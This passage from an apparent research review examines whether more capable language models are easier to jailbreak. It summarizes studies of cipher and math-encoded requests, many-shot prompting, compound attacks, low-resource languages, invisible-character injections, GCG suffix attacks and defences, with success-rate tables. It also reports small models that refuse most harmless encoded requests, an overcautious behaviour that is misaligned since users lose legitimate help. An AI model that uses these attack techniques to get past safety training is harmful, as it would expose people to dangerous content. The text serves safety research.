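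A more capable model can handle harder codes, so attack success should peak at a greater difficulty. Huang, Li and Tang report roughly this pattern, and the most effective codes were harder for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini peaked at the same difficulty, and the Gemini models had no peak, since success kept rising as the codes became easier. The researchers ran their largest searches only on cheaper models, so they located the peaks of the strongest models less precisely.

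The paper's main results only partly support its headline claim that "more capable models are more severely jailbroken" by these codes. Huang, Li and Tang used 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 50 from another, AdvBench. Human reviewers removed answers that an automated judge had wrongly labeled harmful.

| Model | HarmBench success | Attempts allowed | AdvBench success | Attempts allowed |
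|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 92% | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 94% | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 94% | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 88% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 66% | 39 |

When each Claude model faced the same number of attempts on HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the easiest to jailbreak, but Claude 3 Opus was harder to jailbreak than the much weaker Haiku. GPT-4o was harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, even though it faced four more attempts on HarmBench. By a rough calculation, only two of the differences between models in the same family clearly exceed sampling error. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded more often against Sonnet than Opus, which supports the headline claim, but the success rate on AdvBench was 22 points higher for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4o, which contradicts it. GPT-4o mini faced eight more attempts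 on AdvBench, but the researchers had set each model's limit at about the point where success levelled off.

The headline is better supported if "severely" refers to the effort an attack takes or the quality of the answers it gets. On AdvBench, the attack reached 94% success against Opus in six attempts, but took 21 to reach 92% against Haiku. In a separate test on 35 requests with six attempts each, the more capable model in a family had the higher peak success rate. It also scored higher on MMLU at that peak, so its harmful answers may have been better informed. With only 35 requests, however, a single request changes the success rate by about three percentage points.

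Differences in safety training make the comparison even harder. Huang, Li and Tang mention an earlier study in which a different automated attack succeeded on 94% of requests against an early release of GPT-4o. In their own tests, that attack succeeded on 34% against a later release of GPT-4o, which they describe as having stronger safety tuning.

Huang and colleagues also tried 11 previously published encoding attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On HarmBench, the combined success rate was 39.7% for Haiku, 27.8% for Opus and 20.9% for Sonnet, so these attacks worked less often on the more capable Claude models. Newly invented codes succeeded on about 78% to 86% of requests to the same models. Anthropic may have covered more of the known ciphers in safety training without teaching the models to refuse encoded harmful requests in general. Among the GPT models, the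 older ciphers worked more often on the more capable one, succeeding on 28.1% of requests for GPT-4o and 15.3% for GPT-4o mini.

### Overload or missing coverage

Huang and colleagues doubt that mismatched generalization explains these jailbreaks and propose computational overload instead. A model using an invented code has to translate the request, work out an answer, encode it and check for harm, all with limited computation. When translation uses more of it, less is left for the safety check. Their main evidence is that MMLU scores fell steadily as the codes became harder, which shows that the codes interfered with other tasks.

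Which explanation is right affects how developers should respond. More computation should help against overload, while wider safety training should help against missing coverage.

The rise and fall in success doesn't show which of these explanations is right. An easy code leaves a request looking much like the English that safety training covers, while a harder code makes the request both more difficult to read and less familiar. The MMLU results don't show which is right either, because a code can make a model worse at answering questions without causing the missed refusals.

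Experiments by Handa and colleagues suggest that coded requests succeed partly because safety training doesn't cover some ciphers. GPT-4o decoded Base64, ROT13 and swapped words almost perfectly, but gave harmful answers at rates of 10%, 24% and 40% respectively. The rates should have been closer if only the difficulty of decoding mattered. However, a model can decode two ciphers equally well even if one takes more work, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which ciphers GPT-4o's safety training included.

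A guard model doesn't have to compose an answer, yet Huang and colleagues found that guards built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the attack's success on the same model by only about 10 percentage points. Separating the safety check from the work of answering was evidently not enough to stop the attack. A cleaner test would keep the code fixed and vary how much the model reasons before it answers.

### Requests nested in other tasks

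A nested request puts the harmful task inside another task that the model has to carry out. One well-known attack, DeepInception, sets the request in a story within a story. Its measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with 50 requests on each of three open models. One automated evaluator counted success on 30% of the requests for Llama 2, 32% for Vicuna and 50% for Qwen3. A classifier trained to detect jailbreaks counted no successes. Without human labels for the same answers, it's unclear which was more accurate.

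Mathematical problems make the nested task much harder. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as problems in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. Eight target models gave harmful answers to an average of 46.3% of the HarmBench requests in this form, compared with 10.0% when the requests were written plainly. Four of the models were also tested with simpler disguises, which only scattered symbols through a request or arranged its pieces as an equation, and they gave harmful answers to an average of 11.0% of those.

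Mathematical notation alone did little to elicit harmful answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simple disguises reduced harmful answers from 10.7% to about 3% or less, while the full mathematical problems raised them to between 51% and 57%. The model apparently detected the harmful requests in the simple disguises but not in the full problems. The full problems were also longer and more complex, so the depth of the disguise may not explain the whole difference.

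Across models, the results partly match the rise-and-fall pattern. Vicuna 13B, an older model with weak mathematical skills, gave harmful answers to between 21% and 45% of the requests, depending on the branch of mathematics. GPT-4o mini did so for 50% to 60% of them, and the much more capable GPT-5 for only 13% to 32%. But Gemini 3 Flash, another recent model, reached 58% to 67%, no improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI also filtered some biology and weapons requests before they reached GPT-5, so its low rates are not entirely due to the model. A single automated judge scored all the answers.

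A similar experiment shows that a capable model can understand such a problem and still refuse. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, rewrote requests as logical expressions. In English, this raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 6%. Sonnet 4 usually explained why the action in the expression was dangerous, so it had clearly understood the request. GPT-4o also understood but mostly complied, so a difference in ability can't easily explain the gap.

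### Compound attacks

Attackers can also combine techniques, provided the model can follow all of them at once. In tests by Wei and colleagues, three simple attacks used separately worked on GPT-4 for 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. Combining the three in one prompt raised the success rate to 56%, and the largest combination, which added further constraints, reached 94%. These combinations were among the elaborate prompts that failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

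Combining techniques in one prompt may work better than trying each separately. On Claude v1.3 the same three attacks worked for 0%, 16% and 38% of requests. If the attacks were independent, at least one would have worked for about 48% of requests, but the combined prompt worked for 66%. For GPT-4 the same calculation gives about 61%, slightly more than the combined prompt achieved. Combining the attacks therefore seems to have been better than trying them separately on Claude but not on GPT-4, although with only 32 requests the difference could be due to chance.

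*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports a larger jump for gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that OpenAI released with open weights. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and combining it with another raised this to 71.4%. These percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on only seven categories of harm. The increase was from one category to five, which gives a p-value of about 0.10 on Fisher's exact test. Adding a third technique made no further difference. The paper also attributes the effect to overload, but it did not measure the model's workload.

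Handa and colleagues' test of layered ciphers on GPT-4o is better evidence that combinations matter. Each cipher alone succeeded on 20 of 50 requests, and the two layered together succeeded on 39. Trying the ciphers separately would have succeeded on that many requests only if they had just one success in common.

### Low-resource languages

Translating a request into a language with little training data, such as Bengali or Swahili, works like a mild code. In 2023 researchers found that it could get past GPT-4's refusals. By 2025 translation alone had little effect on the strongest models that Atil and colleagues tested. They sent 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages to six models. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to no more than 8% of the requests in any language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to no more than 6%. The four smaller open models were much less consistent across languages. Llama 3.1 8B, for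 example, gave unsafe answers to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali.

For plain requests, models were generally safer in the languages they were better at. Across models and languages, Atil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe answers. This supports the optimistic view that more capable models are safer, but models also tend to get more safety training in the languages they know best, which could explain the correlation.

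Jailbreaks weakened or reversed the pattern. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe when the requests were written as logical expressions. A second attack, which combined detailed rules with other text meant to prevent refusal, produced a different ranking of languages. It drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o on 15% of requests in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. Against Sonnet 4, it never succeeded in English but succeeded on 47.5% of requests in Swahili and about as many in Turkish and Chinese. Chinese has plenty of training data, so lack of data can't be the only reason for these gaps. Refusals that held against translation alone and against the attack in English failed when an attacker combined the two.

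Scoring is especially uncertain in this area. For attacks in low-resource languages on three open models, Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 92% to 100% when they searched replies for common refusal words, 50% to 80% with a trained classifier, and 0% to 6% with another language model as the judge. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, found that automated judges agreed with people 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. Atil and colleagues checked their judge against native speakers and found fairly good agreement in nine of their ten languages. They had no Swahili speaker, so Sonnet 4's result in that language is less reliable than the others.

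### Decoding with tools

A model that can run code can write a short program to decode a message instead of decoding it unaided. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested this by hiding instructions, written in invisible characters, in ordinary trivia questions. A model counted as following the hidden instruction if it gave the answer specified there instead of the correct one. Averaged over all the hidden messages, models followed the instructions much more often when they could run code.

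| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |

Even with tools, models followed an encoded message at most 11% of the time when the prompt gave no hint that it was present. Rates were highest, close to 100% for some models, when the prompt explained the encoding or at least pointed out the characters. Tools helped GPT-4o mini little, so a model still needs some skill to use them.

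These instructions were harmless, so the experiment shows which codes models can read and follow, but gives little evidence about whether they would refuse harmful requests written in those codes. It does show how quickly the range of inputs a model can read can grow. If a product lets a model run programs, safety training has to cover codes that the model can't read by itself. Graves also tried a version that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Sonnet 4 then followed the hidden message more often, but GPT-5.2 and Opus 4 followed it less often, which suggests that those two recognized a familiar kind of attack after decoding it.

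### Whether models refuse what they decode

A model that refuses most harmful requests in code may be refusing anything in code, rather than recognizing harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this by sending harmless requests on similar topics in the same form. They replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, which the four small open models they tested could nearly always read. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless coded requests. In plain text, it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5 7B did better, refusing 91% of the harmful coded requests and 30% of the harmless ones. An ordinary attack benchmark would rate both models as very safe.

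Llama refused mostly because of the wording around the request. When the researchers kept the introduction about encoded text but left the request in plain English, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen2.5 refused only 12%, so its extra refusals came from the altered characters. Llama behaved differently with another set of unusual letters, refusing 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so a result for one encoding may not hold for another.

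Further training did help these small models recognize harm in coded requests. The researchers followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, through three stages of training after pretraining. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in altered characters. The model got better at telling harmful from harmless requests in altered characters, but its performance there remained about as far behind plain text as before. This supports both the optimists' view that safety can generalize and the pessimists' view that it may not catch up.

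Larger models appear to be better at distinguishing harmful from harmless coded requests. Handa and colleagues edited their requests to keep the alarming words but make the purpose harmless, then encoded them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly refused at most 16% of these harmless requests under any of the five ciphers. The code alone therefore does not explain why GPT-4o refused harmful requests, although it still answered 40% of the harmful requests in its two worst single ciphers.

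Whether the newer models refuse a harmful request after decoding it depends heavily on the developer and the disguise. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always refused harmful English requests written in formal logic. GPT-5 refused most of the mathematical problems but was several times more likely to answer them than plain requests, and Gemini 3 Flash answered more than half. All three have since been replaced, so these rates from 2025 and early 2026 may not hold for their successors.

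## Experiments comparing sizes within one model family

Comparing different sizes of one model family is a fairer test of how ability affects attack success rates than comparing models from different developers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, were built with different data, safety training and filters, so a gap between their attack success rates is weak evidence about the effect of ability. A developer usually builds the sizes in a family around the same time, with the same design and much the same safety training, and researchers can run open-weight models without a company's filters.

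Even so, size is rarely the only difference. The Pythia models, a family made for research, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but Google's larger Gemma 3 models trained on more data than the smaller ones, so comparing their sizes also means comparing amounts of training data. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion.

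Random differences in pretraining can also affect how easily a model is jailbroken. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1B models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three runs per mixture. Runs on the same mixture differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The mixture explained 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse jailbreaks, and the pretraining run explained another 32%, though both estimates are imprecise. Among pairs of models trained on the same mixture, the same attack worked best on both in only 27% of cases. Most studies of size test one model per size, so a small difference between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

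### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested an unusually wide range of model sizes: Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. For most of the experiments, they turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether an IMDB film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords matched, and deciding which of two words was longer.

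Classifiers are useful here because their labels are either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Another advantage is that even tiny models can do most of the tasks. The smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy, and the largest with 99%. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before the attack, so that they would not count a model as vulnerable when it simply couldn't do the task.

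The experiment used three attacks, each of which adds a short, mostly meaningless string to the prompt. One picks the string at random, one (GCG) uses the model's internal workings to find an effective string, and one (BEAST) searches for a string without access to those workings. None of them requires the model to decode a message or follow elaborate instructions. The experiment therefore tests whether larger models are more resistant to attacks in general, and provides little evidence about attacks that exploit a new skill.

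Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about a fiftieth its size. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

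For the seventh task, refusing harmful requests, Howe and colleagues used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. Robustness to GCG rose steadily with size. The comparison may understate this trend because the researchers attacked only requests that a model had refused, and the 0.5B model refused only about 56% of the plain requests, against 98% for the 14B model. The small model was therefore probably tested on the requests it refused most reliably, and it still did worst. Howe and colleagues think the larger models did better because they learn more from the same safety training, but they had no versions without that training to compare on this task.

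### Training against attacks

The researchers tested that explanation on the classifiers using adversarial training. In each round they attacked the model, added the attacked examples to its training data with the correct labels, and trained it again. On several tasks, this cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

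Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall, because they use more for each example. They also kept any initial advantage, but it did not grow.

The most important question for the argument about mismatched generalization is whether this training carried over to attacks it had not covered. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the string elsewhere. When it sat about nine-tenths of the way through, a small change from training, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, a much larger change, no model size was reliably protected, although the researchers ran that resource-intensive test only once.

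Larger models had no such advantage when only the method of attack changed. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes about equally well against the weaker BEAST attack. Training against random strings helped small models resist GCG more than it helped large ones.

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when attackers and defenders both spend more. They measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training, and plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means:

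attack computation needed = c × (training computation)^s

With a slope of s, doubling the training compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by 2^s. If s is 1, the attacker needs twice as much, so the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. All the measured slopes were below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, doubling the training compute raises the compute the attacker needs by only about 41%, so an attacker who also doubles their compute succeeds more than 2% of the time. The defender would have to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs.

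The slope compares rates of growth, so an attack can still require a lot of compute. The constant c also matters. Larger models had higher lines on the plot, meaning that attackers needed more compute for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. It also applies only to attacks that rely mainly on computation, which excludes methods such as typing a request in a cipher.

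### Chat models and published jailbreaks

Studies of chat models disagree about whether size makes them safer. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early experiment at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 workers to red-team chat models, which means trying to make them say harmful things. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Among those trained with human feedback, larger models gave less harmful answers than smaller ones. Size made little difference for plain models, for models only prompted to be harmless, or for a system that generated 16 answers and showed the least harmful ones.

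This is weaker evidence than it looks that larger models are harder to jailbreak, though researchers often cite it for that claim. The harmfulness scores came from the model of human preferences that Anthropic had trained the chat models to satisfy, and larger chat models had learned from larger versions of it. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size in the workers' ratings of their own success. The workers also missed some attacks. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful answers from a model trained with human feedback by asking it to play a malevolent character. This method exploits the model's helpfulness and does not appear in the published data.

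Two years later, *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, contradicted the finding. It reports no correlation between size and robustness within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed substantially between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where attacks succeeded more often on the largest models. For other requests, an attack counted as successful if the model attempted the harmful task, so a weak model could fail the test without producing anything useful.

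A newer study found a steep decline with size. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to each model, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table's last column, calculated from the two rates, shows how much the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain requests | With a jailbreak | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
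| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6 |

The jailbreaks raised the odds of compliance somewhat less for larger models than for smaller ones, and Pal shows that a few errors by the automated judge could explain that difference. If larger models were more vulnerable because they follow elaborate prompts better, their odds should have risen more. The larger models complied less often mainly because they were already more likely to refuse the plain request. The test used well-known attacks, so the result may not hold for new ones.

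Other things varied along with size in this study too. Pal ran the small models locally in a compressed form and reached the large ones through online services, with different settings. The judge also agreed with a human checker least often on the most vulnerable models. About 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to jailbreaks were neither clear refusals nor clear answers, compared with 1.4% for the 72B model. In the harshest test, Pal subtracted every such reply from the success rates. The small models, excluding the unusually robust Phi-3.5-mini, still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

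Other attacks work best on mid-sized models. *JailBound* (2026) found that the 14B Qwen2.5 model was easier to jailbreak than both smaller and larger models in its family, as were the 9B Qwen3.5 model and the 12B Gemma model. This fits the rise-and-fall pattern, but *JailBound* attributes it more generally to an interaction between size, design and safety training. The Qwen2.5 result also conflicts with the GCG results, in which 14B was the most robust size tested, so the ranking of sizes depends on the attack even within one family.

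### Learning from harmful examples

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This ability grows with model size. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. Models also use in-context learning to learn an invented code during a conversation.

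Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested models of several undisclosed sizes from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to need fewer examples before the attack reached a given level of success. The results followed a power law, which, leaving out a constant, is:

−log P = C × n^(−α)

P is the probability of a harmful answer and n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and α sets how quickly the model learns from further examples. Larger models had a higher α.

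Ordinary safety training raised C but did not lower α, so the attack needed more examples but still worked if the prompt was long enough. Training on many-shot attacks had the same limited effect. By the formula, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α). For hypothetical values of α, that is a factor of four if α is 0.5 but only two if α is 1. The same increase in C therefore protects a model less if it learns faster from examples.

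Among the comparisons of size, this is the most direct evidence for the pessimists, because it links the vulnerability to a particular skill, in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, so weakening that skill to remove the vulnerability would also make models less useful. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, which Anthropic has long since replaced. In one test, adding a warning before and after the user's text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% on requests involving deception, but the researchers did not check whether the warning made the model less helpful.

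### Gemma 3: safer or less able?

Google's Gemma 3 family is a recent case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated 1,768 new harmful prompts, so no model could have seen them in training. Most were short, and about half were altered versions of other prompts, so the test mixes plain requests with lightly disguised ones. The table shows how often Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers and how they did on harmless questions about sensitive subjects and on factual questions.

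| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless questions answered | Correct when attempting a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 96.3% | 46% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 99.7% | 86% |

The rise from 1B to 12B is far too large to be sampling error, though the small drop from 12B to 27B could be. An older set of safety tests barely showed the trend, with scores of 93.3% for the 1B model and 92.2% for the 27B. When Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers, they found that the larger model often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full.

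The 1B model's low rate could be because it refuses more, or because its answers contain too little to count as harmful. The scoring doesn't separate these explanations, since it counts both refusals and harmless replies as safe. The paper gives one example of each. The 1B model refused to explain how to manipulate a colleague. When asked how to word a post so that moderators would not remove it, the model gave general advice that left out the evasion techniques the 27B model supplied.

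Some of the difference probably comes from refusals. The 1B model refused 3.7% of the harmless questions in the new test, and the 27B model refused 0.3%. On older tests of the same kind, the figures were 15.7% and 5.4%. But these refusals may only reflect general caution. The factual scores show that lack of ability could also matter, because a model that gets half its facts wrong will often give poor instructions even when it tries to help. To settle the question, someone would have to count the 1B model's refusals separately and check whether its other answers were useful.

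The trend did not hold in every model family. In the same test, the share of unsafe answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss models fell from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B. For Qwen3.5 models, it stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% from 4B to 122B, although they refused many harmless questions. In the Llama 3 family, the 70B model was less safe than the 8B, but Deniz and colleagues did not find the same pattern among the smaller sizes.

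Another way to separate safety from inability is to weaken a single model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) made versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that stop after only some of their layers. The attack was again GCG, which doesn't require the model to understand a disguised request. With Llama 2, general ability rose steadily as more layers ran, but the shallowest version was already easy to jailbreak and the full model was only slightly easier. The shallowest version of Llama 3 was much more robust. Reduced ability therefore didn't reliably protect a model from this attack.

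## Experiments on instruction following itself

Comparing models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of instruction following, because too much else changes with size. Two other kinds of experiment come closer. In one, researchers give a model an instruction it should ignore, so they can count following it as a failure without judging whether the answer is harmful. In the other, they change how strongly a single model follows instructions, or how readily it complies, and observe the effect.

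### Instructions a model should ignore

An embedded instruction is an instruction inside material that a model is only supposed to process, such as a web page it is summarizing. Prompt injection is an attack that uses embedded instructions to take control of the model.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, the model had to repeat or capitalize sentences. The prompt gave a few examples and warned against following any instructions in the sentences that came next. The last sentence was a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarfs, and the right response was to copy it. The researchers measured each model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right continuation, so a higher loss is worse.

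As models grew, the loss fell and then rose again. The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying task. Models trained with about 10^21 arithmetic operations could follow the pattern in the examples. Above that amount, the loss rose in every series of models, and McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the larger models had started to obey the embedded command. Among large models, the loss was highest in two series with extra training on human ratings, which generally improves instruction following.

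The loss can exaggerate this kind of change. If the probability of the right continuation falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model would usually get the answer wrong either way. Some of the rise may therefore come from large models making the same mistakes with more confidence.

It is also unclear from this result whether the larger models were better or worse at following instructions. The prompt contained two conflicting instructions, and a model that followed the prompt reliably would have obeyed the warning and ignored the command. The larger models were better at carrying out commands but worse at working out which one took priority. IFEval mostly measures the ability to carry out commands, because its prompts don't normally contain a second party's instructions.

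### When an example helps

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in a more realistic task. They asked models to translate 817 questions between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian. In the adversarial version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a success if it ended in a question mark, because a translated question should still be a question.

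Larger models sometimes did worse. For GPT-3 and InstructGPT, accuracy on translations from English into German and French peaked at a middle size and then dropped sharply. The base Llama 2 models also got worse with size when the prompt contained no sample translation. With one sample in the prompt, their accuracy rose with size or dipped only slightly before rising.

A single example doesn't always solve the problem, though, since the prompts for the OpenAI models already contained one. Some of the Llama 2 results are also unreliable because, when translating from English without an example, those models often repeated the English question, which the question-mark test counted as a success. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore discount the results in that direction.

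Two later OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 series reversed the downward trend, although they were as large as the biggest GPT-3 model. The chat versions of Llama 2 got worse and then better with size. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that instruction tuning or training on code may have helped these models identify which task they were supposed to do. In the contest, by contrast, the models with extra training did worst. Better instruction following can evidently make a model more likely to follow either of two conflicting instructions.

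### A recent case of inverse scaling

Inverse scaling also appears in newer models. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate training data for other models by writing questions and answers about documents. They inserted a short instruction into the middle of each passage and measured how often the answering model followed it instead of doing the requested task.

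The effect of size was clearest when the embedded instruction directly contradicted the task. Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed one such instruction 26% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion. The researchers sampled 512 passages from each of three document collections, so such large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the trend appeared with only one of the five types of request they tried, the one the embedded instruction contradicted.

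Alimaskina and colleagues conclude that the smallest model resisted mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. Another of their tests supports this. When the embedded text told the model to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase, the 1.7B model complied 62% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the two larger Qwen3 models. When it only had to begin its answer with the phrase, the 1.7B model complied 96.5% of the time.

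Model size had little or no effect on compliance with other instructions. All six models in the study, including models from Google and Meta, nearly always followed an instruction to include a phrase or to refuse. Compliance with an instruction to answer in a particular data format, the kind of constraint IFEval tests, ranged from 31% to 98%, with no consistent relation to size. The Qwen3 result therefore shows that a model's skill can limit an attack, but not that embedded instructions generally work better on larger models.

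### Mixed results in newer tests

Other recent tests give conflicting results on the effect of size and ability. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), models ranked documents, some of which contained instructions meant to change the ranking. Larger models were usually easier to manipulate, though the trend was fairly steady for Gemma 3 and irregular for Qwen3. For Qwen2.5, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found success rates of 47.0% at 7B and 42.5% for a compressed 14B model, a difference that could be due to chance with 480 prompts.

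Results for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, are no more consistent. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that embedded instructions compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of attacks, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a large public competition, reports a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a hard science test and attack success. This weakly suggests that more capable models are safer, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3). The model family and its training seemed to matter more. GPT-5 was among the more robust models in the competition, although it was the most vulnerable of the three OpenAI models in *INFUSE*.

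*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models follow ordinary instructions using AlpacaEval 2, which scores the quality of answers to user requests. The table compares two OpenAI models on AlpacaEval 2 and on two tests of embedded instructions. SEP inserts a stray instruction into text that the model should process, and AgentDojo tests whether an agent can be hijacked while using tools.

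| Model | AlpacaEval 2 score | Attack success on SEP | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 37.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 52.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 was better at following users' instructions, but it was more vulnerable on one test and far less vulnerable on the other. Developers probably put most effort into protecting agents, where a hijacking could do real damage. The systems tested are also commercial products that may have defences outside the model, so the figures don't isolate the effect of instruction following.

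### Training a model to ignore them

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model must become worse at following instructions to resist embedded instructions. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that separated trusted instructions from outside text, rewarding answers to the trusted instruction over answers to an instruction hidden in the text. Attack success on SEP fell from 99.7% to 4.0%, while the AlpacaEval 2 score hardly changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after).

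The training also made the model better at rewording commands without carrying them out, a task that requires treating instructions as text. Chen and colleagues found that its success rate rose from 19.8% to 78.9%. The original model could reword a sentence, but it often acted on the command instead.

The protection was much weaker against the GCG attack, which searches for an effective string. Attack success fell from 98.1% to 47.1% for the 70B model and from 87.0% to 20.7% for an 8B Llama model with the same training. The 70B model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and was easier to attack both before and after training, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

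Training can therefore greatly weaken the link between following instructions and being open to hijacking. A model without such training may carry out any instruction it can, so getting better at following instructions makes it easier to hijack.

### What this implies for harmful requests

Tests with embedded instructions provide only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A model should ignore an embedded instruction, even a harmless one, because of where it came from. In an ordinary jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, and the model should refuse because the content is harmful. A model could therefore follow every harmless embedded instruction and still refuse every harmful request.

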